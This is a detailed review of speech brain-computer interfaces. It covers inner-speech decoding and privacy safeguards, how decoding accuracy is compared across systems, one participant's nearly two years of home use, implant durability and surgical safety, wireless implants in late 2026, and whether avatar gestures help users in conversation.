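Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied inner speech in four people with microelectrodes, including T12 and T15. They first compared brain activity when participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words. Attempted and imagined words produced similar patterns, but the patterns for imagined words were weaker. In T12, a classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying, compared with 14.3% by chance.

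Three of the four participants then used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time. Word error rates were 14% to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary. T15 and a woman known as T16 tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26% to 54%. All three participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort, but its error rates were several times higher than the best results for attempted speech.

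The privacy concern turned out to be realistic. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode cued inner speech better than chance in all three people. The researchers also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for:

- T12 memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The speech area contained information about the sequence while she was remembering it, probably because she was repeating words such as "up, right, up" to herself. With a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, the direction was not decodable.
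- T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen. A decoder limited to number words produced higher numbers as the count went on.
- Participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish.

The device therefore cannot simply read private thoughts, but its output can include fragments of silent counting or rehearsal. A difference in average neural activity between attempted and imagined speech, along what Kunz and colleagues call the "motor-intent" dimension, helps to prevent this. The difference was present even in T17, a man with ALS who could move only his eyes, so the brain can apparently still distinguish attempted from imagined speech when no muscle responds.

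The researchers tested two safeguards. For systems based on attempted speech, they labelled inner speech as silence in the training data. The decoder learned to ignore inner speech and still decoded attempted speech as well as before, but they tested this only offline. For systems based on inner speech, they added a keyword that the user had to imagine to unlock the decoder. In real-time tests with only one participant, T12, the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time. The published confidence interval of 93.23% to 99.97% matches 79 correct trials out of 80 and means the true error rate could be almost 7%.

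A gesture decoder could use the first safeguard too. If users sometimes imagine waving without meaning to wave, engineers could record imagined gestures and label them as rest. The motor-intent signal that makes this work for speech was recorded with microelectrodes, and it may be weaker or harder to separate in ECoG recordings.

### Why the scores do not form one ranking

The main systems differ in almost every respect that affects an error rate:

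| System | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Speed | Errors | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 2021 | Man, stroke | 128, ECoG | 50 words | 15 words/min | 25.6% of words | Text |
| UCSF, 2022 | Same man | 128, ECoG | 1,152 words, spelled | 7 words/min | 6.1% of characters | Text |
| Stanford, 2023 | T12, ALS | 256, microelectrode | 125,000 words | 62 words/min | 23.8% of words | Text |
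| UCSF, 2023 | Woman, stroke | 253, ECoG | 1,024 words | 78 words/min | 25.5% of words in text, 54.4% in voice | Text, voice, face |
| UC Davis, 2024 | T15, ALS | 256, microelectrode | 125,000 words | 32 words/min | 2.5% of words | Text, then read aloud |
| UCSF and Berkeley, 2025 | Same woman as 2023 | 253, ECoG | 1,024 words | 47.5 words/min | Higher for voice than for text | Streamed voice, text |
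| UC Davis, 2025 | T15 | 256, microelectrode | Unlimited | Immediate | 43.75% of words | Voice with intonation |
| Stanford, 2025 (inner speech) | T15 and T16 | 256 each, microelectrode | 125,000 words | Self-paced | 26–54% of words | Text |

These eight rows represent only five people, two of whom could still make some sounds while using the best-performing systems. The errors also differ in kind, since a wrong character may leave a word readable, while a listener's mistake depends on both the decoder and the listener.

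A percentage from a closed set of options is even harder to place in the table. The 94.34% and the 43.75% for T15's voice come from the same system, and the first looks far better mainly because listeners had only six options. Choosing among 10 phrases simplifies the decoder's task in the same way, so the 2026 speech scores of 75% and 100% can't be read as error rates of 25% and 0% and added to the column.

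Information theory offers a partial solution. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A common formula for BCIs gives the information in one choice from V equally likely options, if the decoder is right with probability P and spreads its errors evenly:

bits = log₂ V + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (V − 1)]

A perfect choice from 10 phrases conveys 3.3 bits, and a choice that is right 75% of the time conveys 1.7. Adding a perfect choice from 10 gestures to a perfect choice of phrase brings the total to 6.6 bits. By this measure, the woman in the 2023 trial conveyed about as much with a single word, since a word decoded from a list of 1,024 with 75% accuracy conveys 6.7 bits. The true figure for her words is lower, because words in a sentence are partly predictable and the language model had already used that predictability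 to decode them. Phrases in a conversation are predictable too, so they also convey less than calculated here.

The formula also assumes that users only want to say things on the list. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) correct for this in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* by multiplying the information per supported word by the share of intended words that the system supports. In their example, a user is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words. A system that decodes 50 of them perfectly supports 5% of what the user wants to say and conveys 0.28 bits per intended word. A system that supports all 1,000 but is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits, about 14 times as much.

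They then rescored earlier trials against word frequencies in film and television subtitles. UCSF's 2021 system conveyed 4.7% of the information in the words people use, and UC Davis' 2024 system conveyed 93.7%. Stanford's system conveyed 6.4% with a 50-word vocabulary and 72.0% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The biggest gain came from expanding Stanford's vocabulary, even though its word error rate rose from 9.1% to 23.8%.

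The ranking depends on what the user needs to say. The score for Stanford's 50-word version rose from 6.4% to 40.4%, and UCSF's from 4.7% to 30.7%, when they were measured against a vocabulary designed for users of assistive communication devices, because their lists contained many words useful in care. Ten well-chosen phrases could likewise cover a good share of a user's routine exchanges but almost none of the language as a whole. Jayalath and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for users expressing a missing word in another way. It also counts only words, so a correctly decoded nod doesn't raise the score.

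## Use at home, durability and safety

The best evidence of how a speech implant performs in daily life comes from Casey Harrell (T15), the UC Davis participant in the beep experiment and several of the speech trials. Over nearly two years, he communicated almost 2 million words through his implant at home, although only about half of his sentences came out exactly right the first time. He still needed a carer to connect him each day. Safety data for wired implants like his come from too few people to rule out uncommon complications.

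### Nearly two years of use

Harrell received his four microelectrode arrays in 2023. Card and colleagues sent the signals from all 256 electrodes to three parallel decoders, one each for words, cursor movements and clicks. At first, he clicked by attempting to make a fist.

The speech decoder ran continuously in the background. The cursor and click decoders stayed off until he turned them on by looking at an on-screen button, which took 0.5 to 1 second. While they were off, talking could not move the cursor by accident. The avatar system has to rely on its rest class rather than a switch, because a user can't look at a button before every nod or wave.

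For the first 280 days after surgery, Harrell could use the system only when a researcher came to connect it, which happened two to four times a week according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then amended the trial's permission so that his carers could connect him whenever he wanted. His average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days. The amended permission probably helped his daily life as much as any improvement in the decoder did.

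The 3,801 hours cover all his personal use, including roughly 300 hours from the early period when a researcher was present and time when the system was on but idle. At his average of 56 words per minute, 1,960,163 words take about 583 hours, or 15% of the total. For most of the remaining time, the speech decoder had to avoid producing words while he listened, thought or used his computer.

Harrell used the system to talk to family and friends, write emails, join video calls and keep a full-time job. Without it, he could type 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse or communicate 6.8 words per minute through people who had learned to interpret his speech.

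### What the 99% accuracy refers to

Card and colleagues measured the 99% in research sessions, by asking Harrell to repeat sentences from a screen and comparing the decoded words with the originals. He spoke aloud in these tests. At home he gradually stopped making sound and only moved his face and mouth, because this took less effort. It was also faster but less accurate:

| Setting | Way of speaking | Words per minute | Result |
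|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentences | Aloud | 30.6 | More than 99% of words correct |
| Prompted sentences | Silently | 49.7 | 96.5% of words correct |
| His own sentences | His choice, increasingly silent | 56 | 53.3% of sentences correct at once |

The researchers couldn't know what Harrell meant to say at home, so he rated each of the 183,060 sentences himself. Of these, 53.3% were correct at once, 12.9% were correct after he fixed them on the screen, and 26.1% were mostly correct. The study's abstract combines these three groups into its 92% figure, but a sentence needed only about two-thirds of its words to be right to count as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7% were incorrect, which is about 32 sentences for each day he used the system.

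Part of the gap between 99% and 53.3% arises because the first is a percentage of words and the second is a percentage of sentences. Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent and every sentence had this length, 99% word accuracy would make about 90% of sentences perfect, and 96.5% would make 68% perfect. His actual result of 53.3% was lower than either estimate. Accuracy varied with fatigue, speed and topic, and for most of the period he used an older decoder than the one that scored best in the prompted tests.

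Self-ratings can be wrong, but Harrell had good reason to rate strictly because the system used his ratings to train itself. He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences.

### How the decoders stayed accurate

Microelectrode signals drift from day to day because, for example, a neuron fires faster than it did yesterday or the array picks up a different neuron. Harrell's final speech decoder, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), adapted to these changes in several ways:

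1. It rescaled each signal using the previous 5 to 20 sentences.
2. It added a correction for the day: x′(t) = x(t) + b, where x(t) is the set of signals at time t and b is a set of offsets that the decoder learned for that day.
3. After five or six new sentences, it began to retrain in the background. About two-thirds of new sentences went into training, mixed with sentences from three earlier days, and the rest served as a test. The system kept a new version only if it did better on the test sentences.
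4. Between sessions, the researchers retrained the whole network on all the usable recordings they had collected, which took 24 to 36 hours on one graphics processor.

The daily correction works well if, for example, an electrode's activity is higher by the same amount for every word, but it can't help if a neuron disappears or starts responding to different sounds. Retraining can compensate for some of those changes by making the network rely more on other electrodes.

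Harrell could also choose to say up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of the day. Calibrating the cursor took longer because it had no background training. With the first decoder, he needed an average of 16.9 minutes of calibration a day. A recurrent network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions reduced this to 9.2 minutes, and he gained control of the cursor within the first 0.8 minutes.

Background training requires a record of what the user meant, which Harrell provided by confirming sentences. A combined system would need a similar record for gestures. Asking the user to rate every nod would interrupt the conversation, so designers might have to ask only occasionally or have the user do more prompted practice.

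### What the carer did and what Harrell did himself

Carers attached the recording equipment to the two connectors on Harrell's head and turned on the computers. Setup took about 20 minutes, and he could then use the system for up to 19 hours without further help. The four computers sat on a wheeled cart that could be moved around the house but not taken out of it.

Harrell relied on his eyes as well as his implant, usually using gaze to choose menu options, correct words and rate sentences. Gaze was faster than the brain-controlled cursor on a grid of large buttons (2.59 against 1.67 bits per second) but much slower on a grid of small tiles (0.80 against 2.90). The cursor could also operate the menus, but Harrell's use of the system doesn't show how well all of it would work for someone who had lost control of their eyes.

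Harrell's use was "independent" in the sense that no researcher had to be in the room, but the team kept fixing bugs, adding features he requested and replacing decoders. A hospital that gave the same device to 50 people would need another way to provide that support.

### What one case can show

Harrell's experience shows that a person with severe paralysis can use a speech implant at home for most of the day, with only carers setting it up. The device was also useful to him, since he had other ways to communicate but chose this one on 92% of days once he was free to.

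One person's results can't show how often the method would succeed. By the calculation used earlier for the two avatar users, one success in one person is compatible with a success rate of only 5%. Harrell could also still make sounds and move his eyes and, to some extent, his neck. His results improved over time, but the software changed during that period, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from practice.

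Unlike the UCSF participants, he had microelectrodes, and at home he combined speech with cursor control instead of gestures. The study therefore supports the idea that decoders can keep working in daily life, but we can't use it to predict how accurate the avatar would be at home.

### Typing with attempted finger movements

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, March 2026) describes another way to communicate. The study came from BrainGate, the group of universities and hospitals whose trial Harrell also joined. Two people typed on a standard keyboard layout by attempting to move their fingers. Each letter corresponded to one of ten fingers and one of three movements (up, down or curled), which gave 30 combinations, enough for the alphabet. A language model then corrected the text.

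At his best, T18, a man with a spinal-cord injury, typed 22 words (110 characters) a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*. The other participant, T17, has advanced ALS and reached 47 characters a minute. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* reports that T18 had 384 electrodes across both hemispheres and T17 had 128 on one side. The difference in electrodes probably explains some of the gap in speed, but so might their different conditions.

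Both participants needed as few as 30 practice sentences, and both typed where they lived, but they did not use the device independently at home as Harrell did. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a later paper on T18, describes research sessions at his residence, not a device he could use whenever he wished.

Typing is slower than Harrell's speech, but it could suit someone whose speech area is damaged, and it offers more privacy than speech-to-text systems (Nature Asia, 2026). It also shows how much attempted hand movements can convey. The avatar's gesture decoder chose from 10 gestures, whereas T18 used finger movements to write any sentence he liked. An implant that covers the hand area could in principle offer both gestures and typing, although the typing results came from microelectrodes.

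Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the technology. Mass General Brigham discloses that Stanford University has licensed inventions by two of them, Sergey Stavisky and Francis Willett, to Blackrock Neurotech and Neuralink.

### How long the signals last

Nineteen months after surgery, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of Harrell's microelectrode arrays could still detect neurons firing at least twice a second. His results weaken, at least over two years, the usual argument for ECoG, which is that its signals are steadier than those of microelectrodes.

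Card and colleagues also compared the pattern of speech activity across electrodes on different days. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape and 0 when they have nothing in common. On three of the four arrays, it stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech. The decoder's performance stayed stable while it kept updating, but it would probably have lost accuracy without updates, because a similarity of 0.6 allows considerable change.

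Longer-term results for microelectrodes are less encouraging. P2, from the memory experiment, had active signals on fewer than half of his channels about eight years after surgery. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes an examination of 980 microelectrodes removed from three people after about 2.6 to 5.8 years. The coating, insulation and tips were damaged, but how the damage related to electrical performance varied with the electrode material, so a worn electrode may still record useful signals.

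Surface electrodes have worked at home for longer than Harrell's implant. Xing and colleagues report that a fully implanted ECoG system remained usable for five years in a person with a spinal-cord injury. A woman with ALS used another system, developed in Utrecht, for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her use declined after about year six and ended at 7.5 years, when her control became unreliable. Her doctors found no technical fault. Her disease may have weakened the brain signals, in which case a more durable electrode would not have helped.

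The Utrecht system detected its user's attempted movements as clicks, which she used to select letters. A click decoder can keep working despite signal changes that would make a sentence decoder fail, so the Utrecht system's long life doesn't guarantee that the UCSF system will last as long. A fair comparison would follow both kinds of electrode for the same number of years, with the same speech task and amount of retraining.

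Her case also shows the risk that someone will come to depend on an implant and then lose it because of a fault, illness or the end of a trial. Accuracy figures don't measure this risk. Xing and colleagues recommend that doctors test a backup method of communication before surgery.

### Surgery and infection

*Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published safety record for this kind of implant. It covers 14 people who received BrainGate microelectrode arrays between 2004 and 2021, with a combined 12,203 days of follow-up, or about 33 years. Harrell is not included because he had his surgery later.

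The researchers attributed 68 medical problems to the device or the surgery, about two per person per year of use. Six were serious. Thirty-five involved irritation or other changes in the skin around the incision or connector, often because carers had cleaned the area too vigorously. No participant had an infection inside the skull or needed the implant removed for safety, and none died or became permanently more disabled because of the implant.

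Four participants had serious complications. Two had seizures four days after surgery. Both had previous brain injuries, and neither had received a full course of preventive medication. A third had prolonged seizures more than 18 months after surgery, and his doctors never found the cause. The fourth developed a blood clot in the lungs after stopping his blood thinners for the operation. All four recovered enough to continue in the trial or return to it.

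Removing an implant also carries risks. Surgeons removed arrays from five participants, three without complications. In one participant, a small piece of brain tissue came away with the array. In the other, the surgeon judged it unsafe to search for the last part of a wire, and a later scan suggested that a short piece might remain. Neither patient had symptoms as a result.

The absence of brain infections is reassuring but not conclusive. If the true rate were 9 infections per 100 person-years, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 33 person-years of use. Rubin and colleagues compare their results with deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for movement disorders that also uses implanted electrodes. Large studies of that treatment report infections in 3% to 5% of patients. Fourteen people are too few to tell whether the infection rate with BCIs is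 higher or lower.

Infections can occur around the connector. *Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis* describes a three-month trial in one stroke patient, who developed a scalp infection at a connector despite regular cleaning and antibiotic cream. The researchers found it by close inspection, treated it and removed the implant on schedule a week later.

Surface arrays have risks too. For electrodes under the brain's outer membrane, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, reports risks of about 1% to 3% for infection, up to 4% for bleeding with symptoms, and below 1% for lasting neurological damage. Xing and colleagues warn that studies of these electrodes in epilepsy patients, who have them for a different purpose, don't match long-term BCI use. They conclude that the evidence can't establish which type of implant is safest. NIH's release on the avatar study doesn't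 report any safety results for the study's three participants.

### Why the connector limits use

A wired system's connector sticks out through the scalp. The skin can't close over it, so bacteria could get in for as long as the person has the implant. Someone has to keep the site clean, attach the cable and make sure nothing pulls on it.

The connector can also fail mechanically. Rubin and colleagues describe how carers accidentally pushed an early participant's head against the headrest of the bed. Recording quality took up to a month to recover substantially, and it then varied more from day to day than before. In another participant, wires inside the connector came loose, and the team repaired them with conductive glue.

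A wireless transmitter can replace the cable, but the connector stays in place. BrainGate has used one since 2017. A fully implanted system puts the electronics under the skin, so the wound can heal completely. The user can move around without a cable, and a carer no longer has to attach anything to the head.

Fitting enough electronics into the body is difficult. An implant has to collect and transmit data using little power, since too much heat would harm the tissue around it. Harrell's equipment took 30,000 measurements per second from each of 256 electrodes, or about 7.7 million per second in total. ECoG needs far fewer because the useful signals are slower. At 1,000 measurements per second each, which is ample for activity up to 150 Hz, 253 electrodes would produce about 253,000 per second. A wireless surface array is therefore easier to build in this respect, although a microelectrode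 implant can also reduce its data by processing the signals before sending them.

### Wireless implants in late 2026

Chang told NIH in September 2026 that his team would soon test a fully implantable, wireless version of the UCSF system, but he gave no date. His laboratory had been working on such a device since at least February 2024, when an NIH grant for it began. NIH RePORTER's *A fully implantable speech neuroprosthesis* describes a wireless ECoG implant that sends data to a portable computer. The plan was to finish the electronics, test their safety, get FDA permission for human trials and try the electrodes during surgery. NIH RePORTER lists the project period as ending in January 2026 and describes the work as preparation for later trials of long-term implants. The grant concerns speech, so it doesn't establish whether the first wireless version will also decode gestures.

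Other groups are further along with wireless implants. In the United States, an investigational device exemption from the FDA lets researchers test an unapproved device in people. Researchers usually begin with an early feasibility study in a few participants. A later pivotal trial gathers the main evidence for an application to sell the device.

The company Paradromics received its exemption in November 2025 for Connexus, a wireless microelectrode implant for speech. Michigan Medicine reports that its surgeons implanted the first one in a woman with motor neuron disease. Paradromics dates the surgery to June 2026. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* describes 421 microelectrodes connected to a transmitter in the chest. On 14 September, the same day as the UCSF publication, Paradromics announced that the woman had chosen her own words and spoken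 to her grandchildren by phone. The company quotes three sentences that the system decoded correctly, but a company can choose its best examples, and three sentences are too few to establish an error rate. In October, the FDA let Paradromics recruit nationwide instead of only within a four-hour drive of a trial site.

Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the FDA had approved LINK, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the announcement doesn't give the trial's length or number of participants, and that permission to run the trial is not approval to sell the implant. People with ALS may be eligible for LINK. Neuralink is also testing speech in a separate trial called VOICE, but Myle, in *Neuralink's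 Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reports that peer-reviewed results were still pending.

A less invasive approach places electrodes in a vein near the brain, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. In the SWITCH trial, four people received such an implant. Xing and colleagues report eight mild side effects, mainly bruising, and no blocked veins after 12 months. Participants had to take drugs to prevent blood clots, and these drugs carry a risk of bleeding.

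| Implant | Position of electrodes | People implanted | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF wireless system | Brain surface | None reported | In development, human tests planned |
| Utrecht system | Brain surface | One woman in the long-term report | Use ended after 7.5 years |
| Connexus | In the cortex | First participant in June 2026 | Early feasibility study |
| Neuralink | In the cortex | More than 30 | Pivotal trial approved, according to the company |
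| SWITCH implant | In a vein | Four | 12-month safety results published |

The Utrecht system shows that a wireless ECoG implant can keep working for years in a user's home. UCSF has the harder task of doing this with enough electrodes to decode phrases and gestures together. None of the companies or research groups in the table has reported a wireless implant that does both.

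## What users want and what gestures add to conversation

Chang argues for adding gestures to a speech implant because, as he told NIH, "conversation is about much more than the words being spoken". Interviews with people who have lost speech and movement support his view, but in surveys such people rank conversation itself and accuracy above expressiveness. Gestures help listeners, although most of the evidence is about a different kind of gesture from the ones the avatar made.

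### Surveys of prospective users

Huggins, Wren and Gruis (2011), in *What would brain-computer interface users want?*, surveyed 61 people with ALS from one US clinic by telephone. Carers passed on the answers for about half of them. The researchers asked for the lowest performance that would still make a BCI useful:

| Feature | Performance | People it would satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Commands recognised correctly | At least 90% | 84% |
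| Speed | At least 15 to 19 letters per minute | 72% |
| Accidental exits from standby | At most one every 2 to 4 hours | 84% |
| Setup for 6 to 8 hours of use | 21 to 30 minutes | 74% |

One of the two avatar users exceeded the 90% level for both speech and gestures, while the other reached 75% for speech and 85% for gestures. The speed figure is out of date, because the researchers told people that BCIs of the time typed about 5 letters per minute, and Harrell now communicates at 56 words per minute.

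Accuracy had the highest median importance (10 on a scale of 1 to 10), followed by simple setup (9.5). A reliable standby mode scored 9, and the device's appearance came last. Huggins and colleagues warn that people were imagining a BCI, so performance they called acceptable might frustrate them in daily use.

People with spinal-cord injuries may care more about how a device looks. *Defining Surgical Terminology and Risk for Brain Computer Interface Technologies* describes a large survey in which they preferred an unobtrusive implant that worked without help over a device that was unreliable or embarrassing to use, even if the implant carried a higher surgical risk.

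In *What stakeholders with neurodegenerative conditions value about speech and accuracy*, Fried-Oken, Kinsella and colleagues presented six hypothetical cases to 66 people with neurodegenerative disease. The responses suggested that the balance people want between speed and accuracy may depend on how far their disease has progressed.

Willingness to have surgery is weaker evidence of what people want. In *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people with a stroke or spinal-cord injury about an ECoG implant. Many would accept surgery to regain basic arm control, walking or sensation, but their willingness did not depend on how much function the implant would restore. The researchers caution that this interest may not lead to informed consent in practice. Respondents were also considering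 the use of their own arms, and they might feel differently about surgery that let them gesture through an avatar.

### Speech or hand movement

Metzger and colleagues write in their 2022 spelling paper that many patients would prefer a speech-driven implant to one driven by the arm or hand. They cite a 2021 survey by Branco, Pels and colleagues, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*. The survey supports a preference for attempting an action, but its text doesn't report a clear preference for speech over hand movement.

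The researchers visited 28 of the roughly 124 people in the Netherlands thought to have locked-in syndrome, a state of nearly complete paralysis with intact awareness. Thirteen had a progressive disease such as ALS, and 15 had become locked in suddenly, for example through a stroke. During a three-hour interview, the participants watched short animations of eight ways to control a BCI, imagined using each for about 10 seconds, and ranked their favourite four.

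Attempted speech, attempted hand movement and attempted movement of another body part ranked highest. Counting backwards and methods that rely on the brain's reactions to sights or sounds ranked lowest. People with progressive diseases rated both speech and hand movement higher than people with sudden-onset conditions did.

The animations also limit what we can conclude about speech decoding from the ranking. To keep the comparison fair, every method controlled the same button, which selected a letter. Someone who chose attempted speech was therefore choosing a way to press a button rather than a device that turns whole sentences into text. Branco and colleagues also asked people to assume that the BCI worked perfectly, so the ranking doesn't reflect differences in accuracy or speed.

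The same people ranked six uses for a BCI. Direct personal communication came first, followed by private conversation and writing, general computer use, and control of things like lights and doors. "Emotions and facial expressions" and "artistic expression" were the bottom two, by a wider margin than chance would explain.

A forced ranking shows only what people want most, so someone who puts emotional expression fifth may still want it, and an expressive avatar may still be worth the effort. The examples given for that category were expressing feelings and emojis, not hand gestures. A nod in answer to a question arguably belongs to direct communication, the most popular category. Surveys rarely cover such details. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of social research on BCIs, found that studies of potential users mostly cover only usability.

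### What people miss in conversation

Expressiveness is more prominent in open interviews. For *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?* (2026), van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues interviewed eight people who were or had been locked in, eight relatives and ten health professionals. The locked-in participants answered by email over several weeks, so they had time to type.

All eight described problems with the pace of conversation, and seven mentioned the lack of tone in computer voices. "My tone is a big issue! My husband always thinks I'm mad," one woman wrote. She had no working facial muscles for the first three to five years after her stroke, and wrote that it was "truly awful to not show emotion or character". A man wrote that a joke might be funnier with the right inflection.

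Group conversations were especially hard. People usually signal that they want to speak with a nod, a look or a small sound, and someone who is still typing can't do this in time. By the time the sentence is ready, the others have often changed the subject. An avatar could nod or raise a hand to show that the user has something to say, even before the words are ready. Van Balen and colleagues recommend giving users some way to ask for a turn. They also suggest showing emotion with emoticons on the back of the screen or with an avatar, but they tested neither.

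The interviews show that these problems are real, but they don't show how much accuracy or speed people would give up to solve them. The researchers also chose some participants because they expected those people to have a lot to tell. The most plausible way to reconcile the interviews with the Dutch survey is that people first want a reliable way to talk, then notice what is missing once they have one.

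Relatives can have different priorities from users. One woman used a BCI to call for attention, and it began to go off when she might not have been calling. She wanted the system to respond quickly, but her daughter cared more about knowing that a call was real. The daughter no longer responded to every signal.

### Two kinds of gesture

A wave or a thumbs-up has a fixed meaning that people in the same culture understand without words. Gesture researchers call such gestures emblems. Both of NIH's examples from the 2026 study are emblems, and the nods and shrugs in press accounts also have largely fixed meanings.

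The hand movements people make spontaneously as they talk are different, because their meaning usually depends on the words. Dargue, Sweller and Jones (2019), in *When Our Hands Help Us Understand*, combined the results of earlier experiments and sorted gestures into four standard types, none of which is the emblem. The last column gives the number of groups in which researchers tested the effect of watching each type:

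| Type | Example | Groups tested |
|---|---|---|
| Iconic, depicting an action or object | Raising a closed fist while describing someone picking up a bucket | 28 |
| Metaphoric, depicting an abstract idea | Moving a hand upwards while talking about better grades | 2 |
| Deictic, or pointing | Pointing at an apple while naming it | 16 |
| Beat, stressing a word | Flicking the hand while saying "book" | 2 |

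Another 19 groups watched a mixture.

*The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* gives the example of a speaker who says that a batter hit the ball while tracing a high arc in the air. The words don't mention the ball's path, but listeners later recall a fly ball. To reproduce that gesture, a BCI would have to decode the shape of the movement and match it to the right moment in the sentence. The 2026 system chose from a list of preset gestures, so it could not add this kind of detail.

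### How much gestures help listeners

Dargue and colleagues pooled 83 groups with 3,883 participants and found that gestures improved comprehension by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.72). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the gesture condition would score higher than about 73% of those in the condition without gestures.

That figure is probably too high for someone who only watches, because it includes experiments in which learners made gestures themselves, and those found larger effects on average. Results also varied widely. In four groups of adults from experiments in the 1990s, watching gestures improved scores by only 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the studies tested how well people remembered a story or lesson, whereas in a conversation the listener can ask questions.

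An earlier meta-analysis that Dargue and colleagues discuss found that gestures had larger effects when they added information to the words, and larger effects in children than in adults. *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* notes that gestures may be especially useful in noise, in a second language or with hearing loss. But two experiments in *Understanding Discourse in Face-to-Face Settings* found that spontaneous gestures improved comprehension whether or not the speech was clear.

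We can't tell from these findings how much the avatar's gestures would help. Its listener reads the words on a screen, so gestures aren't needed to make up for unclear sound. A wave with the word "hello" also adds little information. Emblems like the wave are more useful when they replace speech, for example when the user gives a thumbs-up instead of attempting "yes, that's fine", or nods to show that they are following. Story comprehension tests wouldn't measure either of these benefits.

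An article in *Gesture-Speech Integration* (Sweller, Sekine and Hostetter, 2021) reports that emblems improve how listeners perceive and evaluate non-native speech. This is encouraging for people whose speech is hard to follow, but a foreign accent is a different problem from a decoder that shows the wrong phrase.

Timing probably matters too. *Early or synchronized gestures facilitate speech recall* found that gestures help people remember speech when they come before or with the words. The avatar system could delay its text slightly to synchronize it with the gesture, but this would slow down a user who already struggles to keep up.

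### How listeners might respond to an avatar

None of these studies tested how people respond to an avatar that gestures for someone who can't speak. In a lip-reading test in UCSF's 2023 trial, volunteers could partly understand the animated face, but the test didn't measure whether they would enjoy talking to its user.

The closest evidence in the interviews comes from reactions to synthetic voices. One woman's partner had always spoken to her in a regional dialect, but his device could speak only standard Dutch. She found it painful to hear him say he loved her in a stranger's voice. A speech therapist recalled a meeting where all the men used the same computer voice, and nobody could tell who was talking. Avatars could cause similar problems if they looked or moved alike. The 2026 participants could choose their avatar's appearance, but coverage of the study doesn't suggest they could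 give it their own way of waving or shrugging.

All eight locked-in participants described others talking about them instead of to them. An avatar might remind visitors to address the person in the wheelchair, or it might draw their attention away from that person and toward the screen. A nurse who regularly talked to one patient through apps said she no longer noticed the patient's motionless body, so familiarity may matter more than the display.

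Neither NIH's release nor the press accounts report whether the 2026 participants or the people they talked to found conversation better with gestures. Chang calls the study a proof of concept, and its published scores measure decoding. To measure the social benefit, researchers could have the same people hold conversations with the gestures switched on and off, and ask both sides how well they felt understood.

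### The cost of an unintended thumbs-up

Suppose a friend says that her father has died, and the avatar gives a thumbs-up. She may realise that the computer made a mistake, but she still has to wonder about it at a bad moment, and the user has to apologise using a short list of phrases. Other mistakes are harder to notice. If a carer asks whether the user is comfortable and the avatar wrongly gives a thumbs-up, the carer may leave the room.

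Emblems make this problem worse because each is a complete message. A stray nod means "yes", unlike a stray flick of the hand during a sentence, which would mean almost nothing. The gestures that are easiest to list are therefore also among those where mistakes matter most.

Two experiments on metaphors in *Bidirectional effects of speech and gesture* suggest that a false gesture may affect the meaning of a clear sentence without reversing it. A gesture that fitted a metaphor's less usual meaning made people more likely to choose that meaning, but most still favoured the usual one. But a false gesture also makes the listener work harder. *Beat Gestures for Comprehension and Recall* cites brain recordings that show difficulty combining words with gestures that don't match them.

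Listeners don't always notice that a gesture has influenced them. *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* cites research in which interviewers misled eyewitnesses by miming a hat while asking what a man was wearing. A false gesture could therefore give someone a wrong impression that they never think to check.

Frequent errors would also make people doubt the real gestures. In the earlier example, a decoder that wrongly produced a gesture in 1% of its decisions made about seven unwanted gestures an hour. If the user also made ten real gestures in that hour, about 41% of the total would be false. A visitor would soon learn to ignore the gestures, real ones included, as the daughter did with her mother's calls.

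The people with ALS in the 2011 survey would accept an accidental exit from standby once every two to four hours. To meet the same standard for gestures, this decoder could make no more than one false activation in every 1,440 to 2,880 decisions, a rate 14 to 29 times lower than in the example. A user who could turn gestures off while watching television or resting would avoid many of these errors even if the decoder did not improve.

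Users should also be able to turn an avatar's gestures on and off themselves, just as people who can move decide when to keep a straight face. If only a carer could operate the switch, the user would lose that choice, and could also be left unable to gesture when the carer was out of the room.

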